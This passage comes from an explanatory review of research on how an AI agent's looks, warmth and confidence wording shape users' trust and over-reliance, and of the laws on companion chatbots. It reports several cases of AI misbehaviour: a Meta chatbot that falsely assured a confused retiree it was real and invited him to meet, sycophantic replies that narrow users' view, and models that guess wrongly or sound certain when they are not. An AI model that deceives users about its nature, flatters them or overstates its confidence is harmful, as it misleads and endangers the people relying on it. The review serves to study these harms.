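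Besides differing in tone, the sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view (p < .001 for both), which the researchers suggest may have narrowed users' attention to their own side. Quarrels have no agreed correct answer, so the experiments could not measure how often people accepted wrong advice. But people who have heard only their own side are less able to judge who was at fault, and participants rated the sycophantic model more highly. They reported only an intention to use it again, so the experiments do not show whether they would have done so.

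## Appearance and engagement in products people use

Companies and researchers can also record what people do with an agent over weeks or months, such as how far they walk with a virtual partner, what they buy from an animated salesperson and how they react when a companion changes. These records mostly measure engagement, and very few show whether users believed the agent, let alone whether they accepted its mistakes.

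### Six months with a virtual workout partner

In *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual*, Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 280 students in Lausanne to four groups. Everyone had an app that counted their steps and set a goal of 10,000 a day. One group exercised alone, and another had fellow participants as partners. The other two had an AI partner called Alex, which appeared as a cartoon human in a hoodie marked "AI" in one group and as a cyborg with robotic features in the other. Alex chatted by text, reported invented step counts of its own and sent a message at 1 p.m. if it and the student had not been in touch for a day. The partners were available for three months, and the researchers kept counting steps for another three.

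Alex's appearance made no clear difference to how close people felt to it or how much they walked. The researchers report p = 1.000 for closeness, but they say they used a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. With six comparisons between four groups, any p-value above about .17 becomes 1.000, so this result doesn't show that the groups felt equally close to Alex. The researchers also estimated in advance that the trial had only a 62% chance of detecting a medium-to-large effect, and 54% of participants did not complete it.

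The researchers interviewed 30 participants afterwards. Many of those who had worked with Alex said they soon paid little attention to its appearance and judged it by how it talked. They disliked repetitive messages and badly timed reminders, and liked replies that showed understanding when they missed a goal. Some people with the human-like avatar said it looked like them, but nobody said this of the cyborg. These accounts fit the idea that looks mainly affect first impressions. However, participants were recalling impressions from about six months earlier and explaining what made Alex believable, not what made them trust it.

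Silacci and colleagues also did not set out to make either avatar better-looking. In *Shape of You* (2026), a much shorter virtual-reality workout experiment, slim and muscular avatars did make people feel closer to the other exerciser.

People rated their bond with Alex at about 4 to 4.5 out of 7, compared with 2.5 to 2.7 for a human partner. Alex always replied, whereas some human pairs never exchanged a message. But the stronger bond did not lead people to walk more. The table shows how weekly steps changed compared with the two weeks before people had a partner. The figures are estimates from a statistical model and appear to be in standard deviations.

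| Partner | During the three months with partners | During the next three months |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | +0.22 |
| Another participant | −0.15 | +0.17 |
| Alex as a human | −0.21 | +0.02 |
| Alex as a cyborg | −0.21 | +0.10 |

Steps fell in every group over the winter, and fell more among people with either version of Alex than among people with no partner (p ≤ .001). This is the opposite of what Silacci and colleagues predicted, which was that AI partners would increase activity, though they count it as partial support. Neither Alex group differed significantly from the solo group in total steps, so the safest conclusion is that Alex didn't help.

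### Selling through a digital face

Online shops can measure behaviour more directly, through sales. *AI-Powered Digital Streamers in Online Retail* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied animated salespeople who present products in live videos. UBC News' *AI salespeople aren't better than humans… yet* (2025) reports the results. The researchers first compared sales of 328 fashion products on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site, before and after the retailer introduced digital streamers. Human streamers promoted 74 products, digital streamers promoted 72, and the other 182 had no streamer. Human streamers raised sales significantly, while digital ones did barely better than no streamer.

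The researchers did not assign these products at random, so the retailer may have given its human streamers the products most likely to sell. They then ran a randomised experiment at an online grocer, starting with a basic cartoon-like avatar and gradually adding features. Letting the avatar answer viewers' questions in real time raised the number of products sold by 25% and revenue by 86%. More human-like voices and better looks also helped, but less. Only the avatars that answered questions sold as much as human streamers.

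As in the students' comments about Alex, conversation mattered more than looks. But sales are not a measure of trust. A lottery for viewers raised the number of products sold by 17% and revenue by 70%, which isn't evidence that viewers found the avatar more reliable. An avatar that answers questions may likewise sell more because its answers are useful.

Some digital salespeople have done much better. Fan (2025) describes a six-hour livestream by a digital copy of Luo Yonghao, a well-known Chinese entrepreneur, which sold goods worth more than 55 million yuan ($7.7 million). In some important categories, it took more orders than Luo's own first livestream on the same platform. But Luo was already famous, and as in the experiments with celebrity avatars, a familiar face can influence people for reasons other than its attractiveness.

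People in the industry also distinguish sales from trust. *Virtual humans helping spur e-commerce* (Fan, 2024) quotes a speaker who said that virtual hosts outperformed human ones on sales, viewing time and audience size, but found it difficult to "establish trust with fans". The sales claim conflicts with Liu and colleagues' data, and no comparison is given that would let readers check it.

### Voice assistants and perceived risk

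A pleasant voice may keep people using a product by making them worry less about it. Andrew Chen of the University of Kansas and colleagues surveyed 277 users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, according to KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*. People who found their assistant more human-like enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. Human-likeness was linked to perceived risk only through enjoyment. Each further increase in comfort went with a larger fall in perceived risk.

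Chen's explanation is that users judge the system's safety by their feelings because they can't see how it works. This is close to the idea that affective trust fills in for missing evidence. Chen also says that people trust an assistant more if it looks attractive, but the reported results are about human-likeness.

A survey can't establish whether thinking of an assistant as human makes people worry less about security. People who already worry little may enjoy their assistants more for that reason, and may then think of them as more human. The sample also consisted of users, so it would have missed anyone who had stopped using an assistant because of such worries. Perceiving less risk is a mistake only if the actual risk is higher than users think, and the survey did not measure actual risk. Someone with a secure device and exaggerated fears would judge the risk more accurately if they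 worried less.

*Effects of attractions and social attributes on peoples' usage intention* reports a similar chain for chatbots. Users who found a chatbot more attractive had a stronger sense of a social relationship with it and felt more supported by it, which was linked to intending to use it and depending on it. "Attraction" here must cover more than looks, because chatbots like ChatGPT have no face.

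Engagement might eventually lead to trust. *The effects of responsiveness, perceived warmth, and anthropomorphism*, a paper on students' use of AI for learning, suggests that users may become attached to a conversational agent before judging it reliable, the reverse of the usual order, and then become more willing to rely on its recommendations. But people who use an agent more also have more chances to see it fail, so frequent use could make trust better calibrated where mistakes are easy to notice and increase over-trust where they are not.

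### Characters built to be attractive

Companion apps offer the clearest examples of attractive agents in everyday use. Scientific American reports that more than half a billion people have downloaded products such as Xiaoice and Replika, which provide customisable virtual companions. By the companies' own figures, tens of millions use them each month, so at most about a fifth of the people who downloaded a companion still use one regularly. *How Do Fans Use AI Social Chatbots* reports that the number of companion chatbots rose by 700% between 2022 and 2025 and continued to rise in 2026.

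Many people also use general-purpose chatbots this way. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) cites a poll in which 27% of Americans said they used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection.

Few companies have made looks as central to a companion as xAI (now SpaceXSI, according to its *Terms of Service*, 2026). Its chatbot, Grok, offers subscribers an animated character called Ani. Ferra.ru's *Илон Маск потребовал у сотрудниц xAI внешность и голос* (2025), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes Ani as a sexualised cartoon figure in the style of Japanese dating games. Elon Musk personally oversaw its creation. The company required female employees to provide recordings of their faces and voices for training, although some were uneasy about how it would use them.

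This shows that the company thought looks and voice were important, but not that they work. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) cites a report that sexual or otherwise explicit uses account for "well over half" of Grok's traffic. Grok also generates images and videos, so this figure doesn't show how many people talk to Ani, how long they stay or whether they believe what it tells them.

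Extra engagement can do harm even if trust doesn't change. Suppose someone asks a chatbot ten questions a week and it answers 80% of them correctly. If the user accepts 35% of the wrong answers, the estimated rate for the neutral chatbot in the six-question quiz, they accept an average of 0.7 wrong answers a week. If a more appealing character leads them to ask 20 questions a week, that average doubles to 1.4, even though they still accept the same share of wrong answers. The number of right answers they accept also doubles, so whether the extra use is worthwhile depends on how accurate the chatbot is and how much harm a mistake does.

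### A fatal invitation

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes a well-documented case in which a user acted on a chatbot's false statements. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, had suffered a stroke and had recently had bouts of confusion. He exchanged Facebook messages with "Big sis Billie", a character Meta had developed from an earlier one with the likeness of the model Kendall Jenner. The new version had a stylised picture of a different dark-haired young woman.

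The conversation began with a warning that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the warning off the screen. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared next to the picture, with "AI" in smaller type under the name. The chatbot flirted with Wongbandue and suggested they meet. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it assured him that it was and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025, he fell while hurrying to catch a train to New York, and he died after three days on life support.

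This was over-trust in the strict sense, because Wongbandue accepted a false answer to a direct question and acted on it. It is much less clear that the picture caused it. His daughter thinks he probably wouldn't have believed a woman was waiting for him if the chatbot hadn't claimed to be real. The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also emphasises that claim. The flirtation, the check mark and his confusion may all have contributed. Months of growing attachment evidently weren't necessary, since the whole transcript was only about a thousand words long.

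Meta declined to comment on the death or explain why it let chatbots say they were real people, but said that the character "is not Kendall Jenner and does not purport to be". Horwitz also obtained Meta's internal rules, which did not forbid chatbots from saying they were real or proposing meetings. The rules allowed false medical advice because there was "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". After Reuters asked about the document, Meta removed passages that permitted romantic conversations with children, but kept the provisions on false information and romantic role-play with adults. Current and former employees told Reuters that the rules reflected the company's emphasis on engagement.

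Other alleged harms involve chatbots with no attractive character. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who is suing OpenAI over the design of ChatGPT after her daughter's death. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports a North Carolina couple's allegation that Google's Gemini, which their 13-year-old daughter used on a school laptop, drew her into a "life-threatening obsession". No court has yet decided these claims, but if they are true, a chatbot can gain dangerous influence over a user without an attractive appearance.

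Cases like these can show that a kind of harm is possible, but not how common it is or which product feature caused it. An attractive companion usually also flatters its users, remembers what they say and is available all night. Its heaviest users may be lonely, and they chose the product and often the character themselves. Someone who already wants a relationship may choose a beautiful avatar, in which case the beauty is a result of the attachment and not its cause. News reports also distort the picture because they rarely cover users who enjoy chatting with an avatar but ignore its advice.

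### When a companion changes

Updates to a product provide somewhat better evidence, because they affect many users at once and the users don't choose them. Boles describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues analyzed 54,861 posts on Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. In February 2023, Replika's maker, Luka, abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder and less flattering than its predecessor.

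Between the 30 days before each update and the 30 days after, the share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users described their chatbot as "gone" or as "someone else". Mental health also came up in about 20% of the Replika posts and 15% of the ChatGPT posts that expressed this kind of loss.

In both cases, a change in the chatbot's behaviour, not its appearance, upset users. Some ChatGPT users also grieved even though it had no face, so behaviour alone can sustain a strong attachment. The study does not show that looks are unimportant, because neither company replaced an attractive avatar with a plain one while keeping the conversation the same.

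The reaction was stronger for Replika, which De Freitas and colleagues relate to its focus on intimate relationships. But the two updates also differed greatly, since one removed a feature without notice and the other changed a model's tone after an announcement. People who post on Reddit are likely to be heavier users than most. Some of the negative posts may have been ordinary complaints about a worse product, although the rise in posts about loss suggests that product quality was not the only cause.

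### Attachment, addiction or habit?

Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a critical review in which Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots. They concluded that people can form meaningful connections with these agents, but that the studies do not show true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

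Impram and colleagues take their standard for attachment from research on human relationships. A person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them when upset, draws enough security from them to explore the world, and feels distress when they are apart. Liking an agent, enjoying its company or treating it as human does not meet this standard. Addiction requires that the user lose control over the habit, let it crowd out other parts of life, or continue despite real harm, so frequent use or seeking reassurance is not enough. Impram and colleagues argue that researchers often blur these concepts and lump together very different technologies, from animal-like care robots to modern chatbots.

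The review also has weaknesses. The reviewers no longer had the records of their original database search, so they had to check their list of studies again, and they do not claim it is complete. Two of the 12 studies were preprints. With so few studies, the conclusion is only that nobody has yet demonstrated true attachment or addiction, and either may still exist.

De Freitas argues the opposite, that users of AI companions show all four signs of attachment, according to a Harvard summary. His evidence includes interviews with 14 Replika users, which can show that such feelings occur but not how common they are. The Reddit posts are further evidence of one of the four signs, distress at separation, at least among people who chose to write about it.

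There is a similar dispute about whether people become addicted to chatbots. According to UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot* (2026), Karen Shen and colleagues found that some people's chatbot use had become addictive and was affecting their daily lives, and they think chatbot design is partly to blame. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares the grief and anger over Replika's update to withdrawal. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, also favour treating heavy use as a possible behavioural addiction, but their paper is a viewpoint based on early clinical observations. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating* notes that there is no official diagnosis of addiction to social chatbots. Distress after losing something is also a poor test of addiction, since people grieve for friends and pets without being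 addicted to them.

Whichever label is right, it would not show how much these users trust what their companions tell them. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in managing one's emotions. Someone who rarely opens the app might still believe everything it says, and engagement figures would not identify them as a user at risk.

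## How to bring users' trust into line with accuracy

Designers could respond to this evidence in opposite ways. Yuksel and colleagues, who ran the 2017 quiz, would make reliable agents attractive so that people don't ignore them. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *REL-A.I*, worry that people will rely too much on personable agents. They would let designers keep using friendly cues, but carefully. Designers who share this worry could go further and avoid human faces and voices altogether.

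Some evidence supports the first side. In Kulms and Kopp's puzzle game, an animated figure led players to ask for advice sooner. Berger and colleagues also found that people often take too little of an AI's advice. People can over-trust a plain agent too, since Colombatto and Fleming's participants thought an algorithm was more confident than a person who performed just as well.

The evidence from Zhou and colleagues is weaker than their abstract suggests. In a trivia game, 50 people used two agents that answered in the same words, except that one opened half its replies with a phrase such as "I'm happy to help!" On average, these phrases raised perceived warmth by 33% but reliance by only 1.7%. Zhou and colleagues also report in the abstract that people relied 30% more on agents they saw as more competent. They got this figure by grouping participants according to their own opinions of the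 friendly agent, so it doesn't measure the phrases' effect.

### When appeal helps

Whether extra reliance is good or bad depends on how accurate the agent is compared with its user. Suppose a user who works alone gets 65% of questions right, and a more appealing agent leads that user to accept 10 percentage points more of its suggestions, right and wrong alike. Over 100 questions, the user replaces ten of their own answers with the agent's:

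Agent right 83% of the time: 10 × (0.83 − 0.65) = 1.8 more right answers

Agent right 50% of the time: 10 × (0.50 − 0.65) = 1.5 fewer right answers

An agent's appeal therefore helps only where the agent is more accurate than the user. A face that helps a beginner can harm a specialist, because someone who gets 90% right alone would lose 0.7 right answers per 100 by relying more on the agent, which is right 83% of the time. The effect also depends on what the user would have done instead. If they would have looked the answer up in a source that is right 95% of the time, the extra reliance loses them 1.2 right answers per 100.

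Higher stakes alone don't change this. If a wrong answer does the same harm whether it comes from the user or the agent, relying on an agent that makes fewer mistakes than the user still reduces the harm. But when the user can safely leave a question open, the agent's answer also has to be better than no answer. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, relying on the agent is better than not answering only if the agent is right more than 90% of the time.

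The example assumes that appeal affects right and wrong suggestions equally, which may be too kind to it. Let r be the agent's reliability and p the user's accuracy alone, and let ΔH and ΔF be the changes in how often the user accepts right and wrong suggestions. An extra right suggestion helps only if the user would have been wrong without it, and an extra wrong one does harm only if the user would have been right. So, per 100 questions:

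Change in right answers = 100 × [r × (1 − p) × ΔH − (1 − r) × p × ΔF]

The table applies this to four kinds of change, again for a user who gets 65% right alone. The figures for warm wording are rough estimates from Yazan and colleagues' six-question quiz.

| Change to the agent | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Effect if the agent is 83% reliable | Effect if it is 50% reliable |
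|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal with an equal effect on both | +10 points | +10 points | +1.8 | −1.5 |
| Warm wording | +10 points | +18 points | +0.9 | −4.1 |
| A general warning | −10 points | −10 points | −1.8 | +1.5 |
| A clue to particular errors | No change | −10 points | +1.1 | +3.3 |

A general warning lowers trust in right and wrong suggestions alike, just as appeal raises it, and this makes users of a good agent worse off. With the 83% agent, users end up with fewer right answers unless the warning cuts acceptance of wrong suggestions by more than 2.6 points for every point it cuts acceptance of right ones. Only the clue to particular errors helps at both levels of reliability.

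These figures assume that the user is right 65% of the time, whether or not the agent is right. But people and agents often find the same questions hard. When they do, catching one of the agent's errors helps less, because the user is less likely to have the right answer.

### Wording that expresses confidence

An agent can help users judge its accuracy by saying how sure it is, though no real agent can flag its mistakes as perfectly as SAM's voice did in the submarine experiment. Zhou and colleagues tested ordinary phrases taken from nine public language models, which they sorted into expressions of certainty ("I'm certain it's..."), moderate confidence ("I believe it's...") and doubt ("It could be...").

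In their game, the agent gave the opening phrase but not the answer, so participants had to go by the wording. They could rely on the agent, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look the answer up later, which left their score unchanged. The points did not affect their pay. In one experiment, 50 people answered the same 30 geography questions with an agent that often sounded certain and with one that often sounded doubtful. The table shows how often they relied on each.

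| Wording | Agent that often sounded certain | Agent that often sounded doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 95.2% | – |
| Moderately confident | 52.4% | 57.4% |
| Doubtful | – | 9.6% |

The wording made a much bigger difference than the greetings did. But it can improve decisions only if it matches the agent's accuracy. Suppose an agent is right on 83 questions out of 100. It sounds certain on 70 of them, where it is right 95% of the time, and doubtful on the other 30, where it is right 55% of the time. Users who followed the wording as these participants did, and answered with 65% accuracy when they didn't accept the agent's answer, would get about 85 questions right. If the agent used the same phrases at random, they would get only about 78 right, fewer than the 83 they would get by accepting every answer.

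Participants rated the doubtful agent's competence at 2.45 out of 5, against 3.35 for the other agent, and only 39.8% were willing to work with it again, compared with 74% for the other. A company that wants people to come back therefore has a reason to make its agent sound certain. Yuksel and colleagues might answer that a pleasant face could keep people using an agent that admits doubt. That seems a better use of attractiveness than making up for a machine's deficiencies, but testing whether it works would take an experiment that varied both looks and wording.

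The effect of a phrase also depends on how the speaker usually talks. Participants relied slightly less on moderately confident wording when it came from the agent that often sounded certain, presumably because "I believe" suggests doubt from a speaker who usually says "I'm certain". The researchers report t(1998) = −62.25, which would be overwhelming evidence, but the 1,998 degrees of freedom come from 1,000 computer-generated resamples of each agent's data, not from the 50 participants. Drawing more resamples makes t larger. Dividing by the square root of 1,000 to correct for this gives about −1.97, which is borderline.

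Reliance also varied by subject. In another of the experiments, people relied on moderately confident wording for 58.5% of college mathematics questions and 49.6% of law questions. Zhou and colleagues think users may still expect computers to be good at calculation, although a language model does not calculate the way a calculator does. They also cite two studies in which people who had used an overconfident system kept making poor decisions about when to rely on it, even after its stated confidence had come to match its accuracy. Correcting an agent's wording after people have started using it may therefore not fully correct their trust.

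Explaining why an AI is uncertain may help some people more than a phrase that only expresses doubt. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, some participants saw the sources of the AI's uncertainty, and a few of them reported using these to "judge when to trust the system less". People who used the underlying evidence more also reported relying on the AI less, while people who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. This doesn't show that reading the evidence made anyone cautious, since people who already doubt an AI are more likely to check the evidence.

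### Warnings and explanations

Raees and Papangelis use "appropriate reliance" to mean telling right advice from wrong and acting on the difference. A remedy can reduce over-reliance without improving this. Three plausible remedies did poorly by this standard in a randomised experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review. In the experiment, 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images, with advice from a language model. The first remedy was a disclaimer that stayed on the screen. The second highlighted the parts of the answer where the model's confidence was low. The third was advice that only implied an answer, so users had to draw the conclusion themselves.

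All three reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. This would happen if people became warier of both right and wrong advice, as with the general warning in the table. In some conditions, people also became more confident after making a poor decision about whether to rely on the model. It is more surprising that the highlighting failed, because it marked particular words rather than warning about the AI in general. A model's uncertainty about a word may be a poor guide to whether its answer is right, or people may not know how to use the highlights.

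Explanations can make over-trust worse. The same review describes a think-aloud study followed by a large controlled experiment, in which adding an explanation increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. A pleasant face has a similar effect. People relied less on wrong answers when the agent cited its sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Both give users something to check. But the inconsistencies were accidental, and a better model will probably write wrong explanations that are consistent, so users would lose that clue.

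Asking people to verify an answer is a more forceful approach, but Liao and Sundar tested their compulsory verification button only on false advice, so it may have acted as a general warning that would lower trust in accurate advice too.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another way to slow people down is to have them commit to an answer before the agent gives its own. This is one of several "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people think before they can accept advice. The best-known test, cited by Zhou and colleagues, is *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. With 199 participants, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a company that chose designs by customer preference would tend to reject the most effective ones.

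Answering first may also cause under-trust, because people can be reluctant to abandon an answer they have committed to. In Berger and colleagues' pooled data, participants had all answered first, and they rejected two-thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them. The data can't show how much of this reluctance came from answering first, but they are a reason not to use the method with an agent that is much more accurate than its users.

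Answering every question before seeing the agent's suggestion also takes time. Users save little effort this way, and may stop using the agent or type anything to get past the prompt. A designer could limit the prompts to decisions where a mistake would be serious, or to answers for which the agent's confidence is low. Both the second option and honest wording require confidence estimates that are a reasonable guide to the agent's mistakes.

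### Track records and models that guess

A track record gives users information about the agent before they judge any particular answer. It can also largely replace looks as a basis for trust, as it did when Rezlescu and colleagues put a summary of past decisions beside each partner's face in the trust game.

An agent's track record must include many answers to give a precise estimate of its reliability. An agent that got 83 of its last 100 answers right could have a true reliability of anywhere from about 74% to 89%. A single overall figure is also a poor guide to reliability on any one subject, but splitting the record by subject leaves fewer answers for each estimate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) splits a factual test of 6,000 questions into 42 topics. That averages about 140 questions per topic, so the results for one topic are only slightly more precise than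 the record of 100 answers.

Even within a topic, accuracy doesn't show how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer, and a wrong guess may look just like a right answer. The current version of Artificial Analysis' test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, measures this with a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all.

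The leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

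The calculation leaves out every question the model got right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of its answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of questions right minus the percentage wrong. The table uses this score to work out roughly how 100 questions turn out for each of four models, with figures rounded. Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads on accuracy.

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Full answers that are right |
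|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79 | 12 | 9 | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |

Accuracy alone favors Opus 5.5 over Gemini 4 Carbon, 65% to 58%, but Opus also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A user who believes everything the model says will pick up 17 false beliefs per 100 questions from Opus and five from Gemini. Which model is more useful depends on how often the user can find the right answer to questions the model leaves unanswered. If they can do so 65% of the time, they end up with about 82 right answers per 100 questions with Gemini and 77 with Opus. If they can do so less than about 37% of the time, they end up with more right answers with Opus, although they will also believe more wrong ones.

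When an agent declines to answer, users can hardly misread its uncertainty, and it gives them fewer wrong answers to accept, however charming it is. But declining alone does not make a model useful. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest hallucination rates on the test, at 8%, but a model could reach 0% by refusing every question. Users need to know both how often an agent answers and how often its answers are right.

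These figures also go out of date quickly. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51% at its launch in September, down from 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose only modestly. Two months later, its successor guessed more often again. The rate also varies with the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium. A company can replace the model behind an embodied agent while keeping the same face and voice, so users who had learned when to believe the old model would see no sign that they needed to learn this again for the new one.

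The test covers hard questions, and the current version leaves out ones that had become too easy. People who ask an agent everyday questions would probably meet fewer errors than the table suggests, so they may get less practice at noticing mistakes.

### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly dealt with disclosure, manipulation and emotional dependence. None of the main rules in the European Union, the United States or China limits how attractive an agent may be.

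The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that explicitly addresses over-trust. It requires companies to design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. The instructions must also state how accurate the system is. Neither requirement applies yet, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for some products, August 2028. An agent that recommends films or answers quiz questions would not normally count as high-risk. Telling overseers about automation bias is also close to giving a general warning, and the experiment with 400 people gives little reason to expect such a warning to improve their judgement.

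Two other parts of the Act apply more widely. Since August 2026, companies have had to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Since February 2025, the Act has banned manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A seductive avatar could in principle be part of such a technique. But the ban would be very hard to apply to a face that makes people somewhat readier to accept honest advice, even if some of the advice turned out to be wrong.

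New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires companies to tell users that the companion is not human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. California requires disclosure when a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and reminders every three hours for users the company knows are minors.

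*价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a comparison of Chinese and American policy, describes these state laws as procedural safeguards. On this account, American legislators treat the AI as a neutral tool, let users decide what kind of relationship they want with it, and step in only to prevent extreme outcomes such as suicide. The regular reminders don't quite fit that description, since they also apply to users in no danger. But neither law tells companies what sort of character they may offer adults.

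China's rules on human-like AI go further. Five government bodies published them on April 10, 2026, as Latham & Watkins explain, and they took effect on July 15. シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) translates all 32 articles into Japanese. Companies may not flatter users so much that they become emotionally dependent and their real relationships suffer, or psychologically manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. They may not make dependence or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. They must tell users they are dealing with an AI, remind them after every two hours of continuous use, and prominently warn anyone who shows signs of excessive dependence. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives.

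These rules target engagement more than accuracy. A legal scholar quoted in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026) expects them to turn companies away from maximum immersion and user "stickiness". The fines are small, however. Companies that refuse to correct a violation or commit a serious one face 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000), and up to twice that if someone's life or health suffers. Regulators can also order a company to stop providing the service, which the company behind a popular app would have more reason to fear.

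The rules apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style and offer ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and education unless these involve such interaction. The rules would therefore not cover most of the agents in the experiments, including those in the 2017 quiz, regardless of how attractive the agents were.

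All three systems require disclosure in some form, but it does not address the main problem in those experiments either. Nearly all the participants knew they were dealing with a machine, and some still accepted its mistakes. Disclosure matters more in cases like that of Thongbue Wongbandue, the retiree who set out to meet Meta's chatbot. The exchange was so short that a reminder every two or three hours might have come too late, and a notice that stayed on the screen would have had a better chance of working.

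The nearest thing to a rule on appearance is a separate Chinese draft on "digital virtual humans", which the government published for comment in April 2026. According to Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services*, the draft defines these as virtual figures that imitate human appearance, and would require labels and measures against addiction. 陈 (2026), a law professor, explains in the commentary *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* that it would also forbid companies to model an avatar on a person's face or voice without their consent. This would affect unauthorised copies of celebrities, but would not limit how attractive an invented face could be. The proposal was still a draft in August 2026.
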